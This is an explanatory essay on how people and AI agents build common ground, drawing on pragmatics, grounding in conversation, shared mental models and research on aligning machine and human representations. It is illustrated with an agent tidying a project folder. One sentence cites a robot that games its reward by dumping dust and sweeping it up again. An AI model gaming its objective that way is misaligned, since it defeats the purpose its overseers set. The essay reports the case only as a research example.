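# Common ground between people and AI systems: what they need to share and how it is built

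## What common ground is, and the four things a person and an AI system need to share

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a joint activity share and treat as shared. In tennis, for example, each player has to assume that the other knows the rules, can serve and volley, sees the same surroundings and intends to keep playing, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Philosophers of language and psychologists of conversation developed the idea for human beings, and researchers now apply it to people who work with AI systems, including agents. Agents are programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out a task over many steps by opening files, running commands or sending messages.

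Suppose a person asks such an agent to clean up a shared project folder before a deadline. The request leaves out which files colleagues are still editing, why the person wants the folder tidied, what they would hate to lose, and why the folder filled up. A human assistant who had worked with the person for several years would know most of this, and the person would know that the assistant knew it. The agent may know some of it too, but the person has little idea which part.

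### Accepted propositions and possible worlds

The philosopher Paul Grice used the phrase "common ground" in lectures in 1967, and Robert Stalnaker built a theory on it, most fully in *Common Ground* (2002). In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) calls the container view, common ground is a set of propositions that everybody in the conversation takes for granted. Each proposition rules out some ways the world might be. The possible worlds compatible with everything accepted so far make up the context set. If we write each accepted proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true, the context set is their intersection, p₁ ∩ p₂ ∩ … ∩ pₙ.

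In a simplified version of the folder example, only three yes-or-no questions are open: whether the deadline is Friday, whether a colleague has the budget file open, and whether anybody needs the old drafts. There are eight possible combinations of answers. Once both parties accept that the deadline is Friday, four remain. If the person then says that a colleague has the budget file open, and the agent accepts it, two remain. On this view, to assert something is to try to reduce the number of combinations that remain possible.

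Propositions can also enter the common ground without anyone asserting them. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may reject the excuse and say her sister can take a bus, but from then on it is common ground that Alice has a sister. Requests to an agent work the same way. An agent that reads "leave the auditors' files alone" can infer that there are auditors and that some of the files are theirs.

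Stalnaker defines common ground in terms of acceptance, which is weaker than belief. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some purpose. A proposition is common ground in a group when every member accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, every member believes that every member accepts it, and so on indefinitely. Suppose Alice, at a party, refers to someone as the man drinking a martini. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because the drink doesn't matter to their conversation. The false proposition that the man is drinking a martini is then part of their common ground.

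When the parties presuppose different things, the context is "defective". Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, how old "he" is. Bob corrects the mistake by answering that she is ten months old. He can do this because he sees both that Alice has presupposed something false and what it is. In another example from the same paper, Alice gestures vaguely across a room and says that "she" is the senior senator from California. Bob can tell that Alice thinks one woman stands out, but he can't tell which, so he can't adopt her presupposition. In practice, the worst case is a defective context that everyone in it believes is sound. An agent that has misread "clean up" as "free some space" is in that position with its user until one of them does something that reveals the mismatch.

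The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that nothing in the content or structure of a set of possible worlds marks it as common ground. If two people each believe that today will stay dry but have never spoken about it, the set that represents what they share may be exactly the same as if they had agreed on it over breakfast. The "and so on upwards" in Stalnaker's definition is needed to distinguish the two cases.

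### Everyone knowing and common knowledge

In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Betty will be in town tomorrow. She can email Fred and Barney the same message separately, or she can write one message to both. Both men will know either way, but only the joint message makes her visit common ground between them. Fred could then ask Barney where to take her for lunch without first finding out whether Barney had heard.

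After the joint message, the visit is common knowledge, which means that each man knows of it, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows that he knows, and so on without end. The term comes from David Lewis; the philosopher Stephen Schiffer called the same thing mutual knowledge. If *E p* means "everybody knows that p", then common knowledge of p is the infinite series *E p*, *E E p*, *E E E p*, and so on, while *E p* alone is only shared knowledge. Common knowledge is the strictest kind of common ground because people can only know what is true, whereas they can also have false beliefs and working assumptions in common.

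*Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) uses a series of stories about a cinema to show that the higher levels matter in ordinary conversation. In one, Ann and Bob read the early edition of the newspaper together and see that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy tonight. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob reads the correction and circles it in red. Ann later sees the correction and recognises his red circle, but Bob has no way of knowing that she has seen it. Now both know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows it, but Bob doesn't know that Ann knows. If she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will probably think of *A Day at the Races*, because as far as he can tell she is still going by the early edition.

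Adding the missing level leaves the same problem one level up. Clark and Marshall construct further versions in which every earlier condition holds and the next one fails, and they give a recipe for continuing forever. For *n* people and *k* levels, the number of separate propositions is *n* + *n*² + … + *n*ᵏ. At four levels, that is 30 propositions for two people, 120 for three, and over 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). People nonetheless say "the movie showing tonight" within a second or two and usually succeed, though they couldn't make infinitely many checks in that time. Clark and Marshall called this the mutual knowledge paradox.

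One solution is to check only the first few levels. Clark and Marshall thought that people sometimes do this in odd situations, but doubted that it is the normal method. Statements about what she knows that he knows that she knows are very hard to hold in mind, and they wrote that a single drink can be enough to make people lose track of anything beyond the fourth level. They also cited a study in which no more than half of twelve-year-olds could handle even the simpler reciprocal relations, although children of six to eight already use phrases like "the dog" appropriately much of the time.

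Their preferred answer is a family of shortcuts they called copresence heuristics. Suppose Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them. Ann sees the candle, and sees Bob looking at it and at her. She need only assume that he is attending at the same time as she is, and that he is rational enough to draw the same conclusions. In the general form, adapted from Lewis, a state of affairs G makes p mutually known if both parties have reason to believe that G holds, G indicates to each that the other has reason to believe this too, and G indicates to both that p. Ann could derive any level of the series from such a basis when needed, so she doesn't have to derive any in advance and can store one item, "we both know about the candle". Lewis had already warned that the series is "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Clark (1996), in *Using Language*,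 thinks most later writers overlooked this remark.

Philosophers still disagree about whether common ground must have infinitely many levels, and some stop at three or so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects to one popular argument for infinitely many levels because being entitled to a further belief is different from having it. For a person working with a machine, it is probably more useful to ask what can serve as the basis for common ground.

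Clark and Marshall list the usual kinds of evidence for common ground, and the weaker kinds need stronger assumptions to make up for it. Physical copresence, as with the candle, is the strongest. Linguistic copresence comes from something one party has said in the other's hearing, and it needs the extra assumption that the hearer understood. Community membership lets two psychiatrists take Freud's theory of neurosis for granted once they mutually know that both are psychiatrists. Each privately finding out the other's profession is not enough. These kinds of evidence are often combined. When someone mentions a candle, its wick also becomes common ground, because everybody knows that candles have wicks.

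An agent and its user have a conversation, so they have linguistic copresence of a sort. Files that both can open are a weaker basis for common ground than they seem, because each party seldom sees the other reading them. A document in the folder is therefore closer to a note on a kitchen table than to the candle. Clark describes a case of this kind, in which he and his son both believe, without justification, that it is common ground that Clark will be home at six. Clark believes this because of a note that his son never read, and his son believes it because of a different note that never reached Clark.

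Community membership is also hard to apply to AI systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that chatbots are never MIT graduates, Lutherans or ski buffs, so nuclear physicists will wonder whether they can talk to one about leptons as they would to a colleague. Current models can usually handle the physics, but no badge, accent or job title shows the physicist which parts of the subject a particular model can handle, and a human colleague's mistakes are a poor guide to the mistakes a model will make.

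Nobody has direct access to common ground. Clark stresses that each party acts on their own belief about what is common, and that two such beliefs can conflict for a long time without anyone noticing. For example, Clark might believe that he and his son both think a shell on the beach is a snail shell, while his son believes they both think it is a conch. They discover the error only when Clark later asks about "the snail shell" and his son asks which one he means.

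Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, pointed out that many studies that seem to show people using common ground would get the same results if each person simply had the information. A proper test has to hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common ground. The same applies to AI systems. If an agent does well after reading the project plan, this shows that the plan was useful to it, but not that it has common ground with the person who wrote the plan.

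### How people ground what they say

People have to keep maintaining common ground as they talk, because speakers stumble and hearers mishear. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) analyses a recorded exchange in which a man it calls Alan hesitantly says to Barbara, "do you and your husband have a car". Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". Although Alan's first sentence was a question, he did not succeed in asking Barbara anything just by saying it.

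Grounding is how the parties establish that they understand well enough what was said or done. Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one party says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, and the contribution is complete when the first party registers that evidence. At the end of a presentation, the hearer may have noticed nothing, noticed that somebody spoke, heard the words correctly, or understood what the speaker meant. Barbara seems to have understood the first part of Alan's question but heard the last phrase without understanding it, so she asked only about that phrase.

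Any move that tests or shows understanding is a grounding act, and repair covers the steps by which the parties notice a misunderstanding and put it right. (In computing, "grounding" has another use. Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann, in *Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, separate the communicative sense from symbol grounding, the mapping of words to objects, images or documents, which is what researchers on language technology more often mean.)

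Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of complaints. This evidence ordinarily includes acknowledgements such as "uh huh" or a nod, a next turn that fits, and continued attention. Relying on acknowledgements could create a second regress, since an "uh huh" is itself an utterance that might need an "uh huh" in return. A fitting next turn stops the regress because it shows understanding while moving the conversation on, as Barbara does when she finally answers the question with "no".

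People need more evidence of understanding when a misunderstanding would matter more. They aim to meet a grounding criterion, which is the mutual belief that the partners have understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* illustrates this with two men meeting at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it matters little whether Michael is punctual, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood the time. People are stricter with reference numbers, and a listener will often read the digits back. By the same reasoning, an agent working in the folder can rename a file with little evidence that it has understood the request, but it should have more before permanently deleting one.

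People also try to limit the work of reaching understanding. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that partners minimise their joint effort, meaning the work both do from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. This principle of least collaborative effort was meant to explain why real speakers depart from the brief, complete utterances prescribed by older accounts that drew on Grice. Speakers start sentences they can't finish, and offer descriptions in a questioning tone, like the man who identified an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?" A perfect description may take the speaker more work than a rough one plus a short query from the listener. Sometimes the speaker can't produce a perfect description at all, because they don't know what the listener knows. The same principle helps to explain why regular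 partners settle on short names for things, temporary agreements that psychologists call conceptual pacts, and why people ground differently by email than across a table, where a nod takes almost no effort.

"Clean up the folder" is a reasonable opening under this principle. The person expects to answer one or two questions later because the request is vague, which takes less effort than drafting a specification. But this assumes that the partner will ask. If the agent starts work without saying anything, the person has made only the first half of a contribution and may well not know it.

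### Shared mental models

Research on teams produced a related idea, the shared mental model, which is a set of compatible pictures that team members hold of the task and of one another's roles and abilities. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, were interested in crews that coordinate well with little talk. According to Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, the 1993 paper proposed that team members share knowledge structures, partly about the task (goals, procedures, equipment, constraints, likely actions) and partly about the team (roles, norms, expertise, capabilities).

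The main use of a shared model is anticipation. In the surgical team that Bisbey and colleagues describe, nurses and physicians who have one foresee one another's needs and know whom to look to when a problem arises. Teams without one can overlook signs of trouble or skip steps in a procedure. Teams need a shared model most when they have no time to talk. In a meta-analysis of work on team cognition, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) put medical and military teams at that end of a spectrum, and groups such as software designers and management consultants at the other.

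Shared mental models and common ground overlap, and writers often conflate them, but common ground also requires each person to be aware that the other shares it. Two nurses who trained at the same school and meet for the first time in an operating theatre may picture the procedure in much the same way before either knows that the other does. They have a shared mental model, but most of it is not yet common ground. Conversely, a report's Friday deadline can be common ground between two colleagues who picture the report quite differently. Mental models also change more slowly, since people carry them from job to job, while common ground shifts with every remark. Shared mental models do not have to be identical. Lindley and colleagues note that the members of a research team may know different things and even disagree, provided they understand those differences well enough to coordinate.

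### Situation, goal, preferences and problem

Definitions of common ground that include only shared beliefs are too narrow for joint work between a person and an agent, and Anikina and colleagues report a call to add desires, intentions and goals. In practice, most of what can go wrong involves one of four things that the two need to share.

Situational understanding is knowing the current state of the task and its surroundings. It is close to situation awareness, a term from the psychology of pilots and operators that is associated with Mica Endsley and covers what is happening now, what it means and what may happen next. Goal understanding is knowing what outcome the activity is meant to reach. Preference understanding is knowing which ways of reaching it the person likes, tolerates or rejects. Problem understanding is knowing how the task is structured: its causes, constraints and possible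 solutions. It draws partly on Roschelle and Teasley's joint problem space, the body of knowledge that people negotiate when solving a problem together, which includes goals, descriptions of the current state, possible actions and the relations among them. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) applies this idea to work with AI.

A colleague is still editing the budget spreadsheet in the folder. The person wants outside reviewers to find the final versions quickly on Friday, and disk space is no concern. The person keeps the old drafts, which look like clutter, as a record of who changed what. The many duplicates come from a fault in the program that synchronises the folder between computers. The program writes a second copy whenever two people save at once.

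An agent can have all of this right except the situation. It archives the budget spreadsheet because the file's date is three weeks old, unaware that the colleague has been working on an unsynchronised copy on a train. An agent that mistakes only the goal leaves the spreadsheet alone, keeps every draft and reports the synchronisation fault, but then compresses the largest files into archives, which halves the folder's size and leaves the reviewers unable to find the figures.

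A mistake about preferences is harder to recognise because the agent does what the person asked. It deletes old drafts that the person wanted to keep, but the final versions are easier to find. Keeping the drafts could also be counted as part of the goal, so the border between goals and preferences is partly a matter of convention. The distinction is still useful because people tend to say what outcome they want without saying which methods they would reject. Often, it never occurred to them that anyone would delete a draft.

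An agent that misses only the synchronisation fault can still satisfy everyone when it delivers the work. It leaves the open spreadsheet undisturbed, arranges the folder for the reviewers, keeps the drafts and removes the true duplicates. But the duplicates are back by the morning of the deadline. Of the four gaps, this one is the most likely to be missed when someone inspects the finished work, because nothing is visibly wrong on the day of delivery.

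The gap can also be on the person's side. The agent may have used logs to trace the duplicates to the synchronisation program while the person still blames careless colleagues. Written records help less than one would hope because, as Lindley and colleagues stress, goals, plans and roles can persist in a shared repository while their current significance changes. For example, a file that correctly said "we are short of space" in March may no longer be accurate.

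An agent might also get all four right and still share no common ground with the person on any of them. In Ann and Bob's terms, the agent knows which film is on, but the person has no reason to think it does. If the agent works in silence, the person can't rely on its having understood and opens every subfolder to check, which loses much of the saving in effort even though the work is good.

### What it means for a machine to understand

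This section describes agents as knowing, believing and understanding things. Lindley and colleagues define these words operationally, so an agent's understanding consists of the representations it maintains and the actions it produces in relation to the work. This definition implies nothing about whether the agent has inner experience. For example, an agent understands that the drafts should be kept if it encodes that fact in its notes or internal states and acts accordingly, even in cases nobody spelled out, such as a draft with an unusual file name.

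The higher levels of common knowledge also affect behaviour. An agent that knows about the open spreadsheet leaves it where it is. If it also represents the person as knowing about the spreadsheet, it will not report it as news.

The operational sense leaves room for doubt about particular behaviour. Poelitz and colleagues question whether mutual knowledge and mutual belief are sensible targets for a person and a language model. A model trained on human conversation can acknowledge, repeat and adopt its partner's terms out of linguistic habit, without a shared plan or goal. They therefore built a puzzle that the two parties can solve only by coordinating their actions, so that success in the task counts as evidence along with the wording. This standard is sensible for the folder too. "Understood, I'll keep the drafts" is a grounding act, but checking whether the drafts are still there on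 Friday gives better evidence of common ground.

The person and the agent can build this common ground in several ways. In conversation, they tell each other things, ask questions, acknowledge what they hear and correct mistakes. By instruction, the person tells the agent what to do, for example to put nothing in the bin without approval. By demonstration, the person might sort one subfolder and leave the agent to infer the pattern for the rest. Through explanation, either side can give the reasons or causes behind an action, a rule or an output. The person might explain why old drafts matter, and the agent why it thinks the duplicates will return. Through experience, each side learns about the other and the task by working together repeatedly. By the tenth folder, the person knows which jobs need checking, and the agent has fewer questions to ask if it keeps any memory of the first nine.

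## When the person and the machine represent the task differently

Suppose the owner of a project folder tells the agent to keep the important files, and the agent replies that it will. The owner considers a file important if the grant report cites it, because the auditors may ask to see it. The agent judges files by their names, dates and sizes, and treats recent ones with "final" in the name as important. The exchange looks like successful grounding until a cited spreadsheet from two years ago disappears. *Alignment Games* (2026) calls this conceptual misalignment and warns that shared language can hide it.

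A person and a machine represent a task differently when they encode the same files using different features and categories. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. Both know the same materials well, but the alchemist would probably learn little from watching the chemist's experiments because he would sort what he saw into the wrong categories.

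### A preference the system has no feature for

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) puts this problem in mathematical form. The paper is about robots that learn from people, but its argument also applies to software agents. A person and a robot perceive the same situation through different senses, so the person receives observations o_H and the robot receives o_R. Each then reduces its observations to what matters for the task, the person with a function φ_H and the robot with a function φ_R. The person's reward function, r_H(φ_H(o_H)), gives a number for how good an outcome is. The robot tries to learn its own version, r_θ(φ_R(o_R)), by adjusting the parameters θ until the function fits the person's demonstrations, corrections or choices. The person's feedback is based on φ_H, but the robot interprets it as if it were based on φ_R.

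In the folder example, suppose φ_R records each file's age, size and format, while the only feature in φ_H that matters is whether the grant report cites the file. Keeping a cited file is worth +1 to the person, keeping an uncited one is worth −1, and deleting any file is worth 0. Now take 100 spreadsheets that are all two years old and 40 kilobytes, of which the report cites 30. The agent encodes all 100 identically, so r_θ must give them the same score whatever θ is. The score that best fits the person's feedback is the average, (30 − 70)/100 = −0.4, so the agent deletes all of them, including the 30 it should have kept. A thousand more corrections would make the estimate more precise, but the agent would still delete those 30 files.

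A feature the agent has may happen to correlate with one it lacks. If most of the files cited in this year's report are PDFs, the agent will learn to keep PDFs and will seem to have understood. The following year the report cites spreadsheets, and the agent deletes them. Bobu and colleagues mention a well-known example of a robot that has to maximise the dust it sweeps up. It dumps dust on the floor and sweeps it up again, because its representation includes the amount collected but not the dust it adds.

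This limit is strict only while the agent's representation, φ_R, stays fixed and the agent can't work out the missing feature from the ones it has. An agent that works from the full contents of the folder may have the grant report among its observations. Bobu and colleagues think that learning from raw observations takes an impractical amount of varied human data, which seems right for robots. But a current language model probably needs only one sentence about the report to look up the citations. If the report exists only in a colleague's email, though, no encoding of the folder will help.

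Designers can also change φ_R itself. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses people's preferences to align a robot's visual representation with the user's, where earlier methods often needed a list of features that somebody had written by hand. Bobu and colleagues want more methods of this sort, in which people teach the representation before they teach the task. They propose to score a representation as follows:

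ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

Here F is a table of weights that rebuilds the person's features from the robot's as closely as possible. The sum is the total remaining error over all situations, and the last term is a penalty, set by λ, for each dimension the robot uses. If the agent adds a "cited" column to its three existing features, F can put a weight of 1 on that column and 0 on the others. This removes the error but adds the penalty for one more dimension. An agent that recorded ten thousand features of every file might also have no error, but its penalty would be large because most of those features are irrelevant and can produce false correlations. F has to be linear because a complicated translation would need too many labelled examples to learn.

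There is some evidence that this kind of teaching works. In one comparison that Bobu and colleagues reproduce, features that people had taught a robot one at a time led to about a third as much alignment error as raw observations did, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

### Measuring similarity from the outside

Nobody can read the person's representation, φ_H, directly, and a neural network's internal states don't come with labels that match a person's. Researchers therefore compare relations between items. They measure how similar every pair of items is for the person and for the network, put each set of similarities in a matrix, and correlate the two matrices. This technique, representational similarity analysis, came to AI from neuroscience and psychology.

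Three files from the folder are enough to show the calculation: a budget spreadsheet, a text document of interview transcripts, and a text document with a party invitation. The grant report cites the first two. The person and two agents each rate the similarity of every pair of files from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Person | Agent that goes by format and date | Agent that has read the grant report |
|---|---|---|---|
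| Budget and transcripts | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Budget and invitation | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Transcripts and invitation | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Each column averages 4. The person's ratings differ from that average by +5, −2 and −3. The ratings of the agent that relies on format and date differ from it by −2, −1 and +3. Multiplying the differences pair by pair gives −10, +2 and −9, which add up to −17. Dividing that sum by √(38 × 14), where 38 and 14 are the two sums of squared differences, gives a correlation of −0.74. For the agent that has read the report, the same steps give 31/√(38 × 26), or 0.99.

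Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but the number grows quickly, since *n* items make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The two parties don't need to have the same features, or even the same number of them. The correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings, so it would be the same for an agent whose ratings were all one point lower.

In a simpler version, the person and the agent each pick the odd one out of three items. The person would pick the invitation, and the agent that compares items by format and date would pick the budget.

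In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between people and language models that similar average ratings could hide. They had 211 students each rate about 32 of 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. Language models answered all 40 questions for all 240 sentences. The researchers correlated the students' and models' average ratings for each type of sentence, then their matrices of the distances between individual sentences. GPT-4's averages correlated with the students' at roughly 0.6 to 0.9, and its matrices at 0.5 to 0.85. For a small Llama model, the matrix correlations were mostly between 0.10 and 0.35, and close to zero for sarcastic sentences. Idioms and slang such as "this food is gas" were generally harder than plain or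 emotional sentences.

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs may come from different representations. That may be true, but both of their measures use the same ratings, so the "representation" is a pattern in behaviour. Averages over a whole type of sentence also hide disagreements about particular sentences, which could explain much of the gap. The four models in the main comparison are now old, although newer and larger models from Google's Gemma family did not match people noticeably better than a small one.

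### Does similarity help?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths gave a theoretical reason to expect that differences in representation can make teaching less efficient. Suppose Alice wants to teach Bob about an object that only she can see, and can only answer questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?" Bob interprets her answers in his own representation, where a fraction ε of them are reversed. He needs at least 1/(1 − h(ε)) answers for each useful bit of information, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). If one answer in ten is reversed, the minimum is about 1.9 answers per bit. If one in four is reversed, it is about 5.3, and if half are reversed, no number is enough. If nine in ten are reversed, the minimum falls back to 1.9, because Bob can reverse every answer if he knows he should.

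The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation between a model's similarity to people and its few-shot learning, the ability to learn a new category from a handful of examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 computer-vision models, using over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. Models that were either very similar or very dissimilar to people learned new categories better than those in the middle, even after the researchers corrected for how well each model did on its original training task. The most similar models also did better on misleading photographs and on drawings of familiar objects. These results are correlations across existing models, so they don't show whether making a model more similar to people would improve it.

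Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried that in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. A vision model maps each picture to a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar things, such as two sheep, end up close together, as Google DeepMind's summary of the work (2025) explains. The models were reasonably good at close comparisons, such as between breeds of dog, but much worse at broad ones. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of their colour, texture and background.

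To correct this, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large model so that its distances reproduced people's odd-one-out choices in an existing dataset. This "teacher" agreed with people 61.7% of the time, close to the maximum of 66.7% possible given how often people disagree with one another. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, the researchers had the teacher, rather than people, label many more triplets of photographs, and they used these labels to fine-tune other models.

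The researchers tested the models on new human judgements, before and after fine-tuning. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models chose the same odd one out as most people in 36% to 57% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. Fine-tuning raised the range to 66% to 69%. This is higher than the 62% agreement among the people themselves, which is possible because the models were compared with the majority's answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority. When the pictures came from a single category, most of the original models scored between 46% and 58%, and the fine-tuned ones between 59% and 63%. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models did before fine-tuning, though newer models may do better.

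Fine-tuning also improved the models' performance on other tasks. With one labelled example per category, the fine-tuned models were more accurate than the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons, and their accuracy on a set of photographs that tend to fool machines rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is better evidence than the 2023 correlations because the researchers changed the representation and measured the effect, but it is limited to images. In the preprint of the same work, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) expected similar problems in language, where training also focuses on telling close alternatives apart. If they are right, an agent might distinguish two versions of a budget and still miss the broader difference between evidence for the auditors and working material.

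All these measurements treat a person's similarity judgments as fixed, though they depend on what the person is attending to. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities groups the canoe and the cart as vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. People who are shown a picture of a deer as context group the dog and the horse as animals and pick the canoe.

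Born and colleagues use the context picture to determine a matrix, A_c, that reweights the dimensions on which the model compares the other pictures. The similarity of items *i* and *j* becomes x_iᵀ A_c x_j, where x_i and x_j are their positions in the model's space. In a toy version with two dimensions, animal and vehicle, the dog is at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is left out. If the deer doubles the weight on animals and halves the weight on vehicles, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is left out.

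On a large set of human judgements, the method improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignored context. It also helped models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already fine-tuned to match human judgements more closely. The only context it handles is a single picture. Born and colleagues leave goals and recent experience to future work, although these probably matter more in an office. For example, someone preparing for the auditors would group the budget with the transcripts, but the same person deciding which files to encrypt would treat the transcripts separately because they name the interviewees. An agent that matched the person's similarity judgements perfectly for the first task could therefore be wrong for the second, even if neither of them had learned or forgotten anything.

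### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Conversely, the machine can have a useful category that people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond to something in its internal representations, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts that people lack.

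Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal space. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered, and searched for a simple direction along which the preferred line always scored at least as high as the others. This produced many candidates, so they applied two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable to another machine. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, the concept had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

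Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first solved puzzles built on those concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead, whereas without it the sacrifice would have lost.

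All four scores rose, from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues reasonably call this a proof of concept. The sample is tiny, the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move. The lessons may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped separate these explanations. The study does suggest that examples can convey a concept when neither side has a word for it, at least if the learner is already one of the best in the world.

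Most people who use AI are not top experts in the task, and they need to talk about it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes new words for this purpose, arguing that familiar labels mislead. If researchers find a unit in a network that responds to positive reviews and call it the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that it may track something different.

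They answer several objections. One is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They reply that a machine with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that people lack, as AlphaZero did. Another is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express anything. They accept that it may, but point out that describing a house every time instead of saying "house" would be awkward, and that nobody could then form the word "houseboat".

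One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that encode it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one test, a model asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 nearly always said 5 or 7. Its chance of hitting a randomly chosen target was only about 20% even after 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would reach 69% after ten. With a new word trained to mean varied answers, the model's guesses spread out and its chances rose sharply. Another new word meant a response that the model itself would rate as good. The model rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for the opposite, which often produced refusals.

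In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to make a small Gemma model give one-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms of the word, its list included "lack". Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means "brief" to these two models but not to people.

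This experiment also gives some support to the objection that existing words are enough. Over seven concepts, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour, the model's own long descriptions of them produced 83%, and its best single synonyms produced only 39%. But the seven were human concepts, such as flattery and brevity, which English was bound to be able to describe. It is still unknown whether a paragraph could do as well for one of AlphaZero's concepts.

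### Similarity without common ground

Two parties can have similar representations without having common ground, because the similarity can arise without any contact between them. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a simulated agent to follow 108 simple instructions, such as going to the red ball, and compared how it encoded the instructions with how several language models did. The agent had learned its encoding only from the actions that each instruction called for. Its agreement with some of the language models was 0.70 to 0.73 on a scale that runs to 1, nearly as high as the language models' agreement with one another, even though none of these systems had any contact with the others.

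The same can be true of a person and an agent. The agent that has read the grant report matches the person's similarities at 0.99, but if it never mentions the report, the person still has to check its work. *TUX* (2026) measures what it calls tacit understanding by how similarly a person and an agent place items under shared headings. This is useful to measure, but a high score could simply mean that both have ordinary good sense. To pass Keysar's test for common ground, a study would also have to vary whether the person knows about the similarity.

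A person and a machine can also work well together when their representations differ, if the person knows how they differ. In Sucholutsky and Griffiths's theory, Bob learns quickly from answers that are nearly all reversed because he knows that they are. Similarly, a person who knows that the agent sorts files only by date can say "keep everything from before March" and get the right result. Their representations still differ, but the person can plan around the difference, and if the agent has told the person how it sorts, the difference is part of their common ground.

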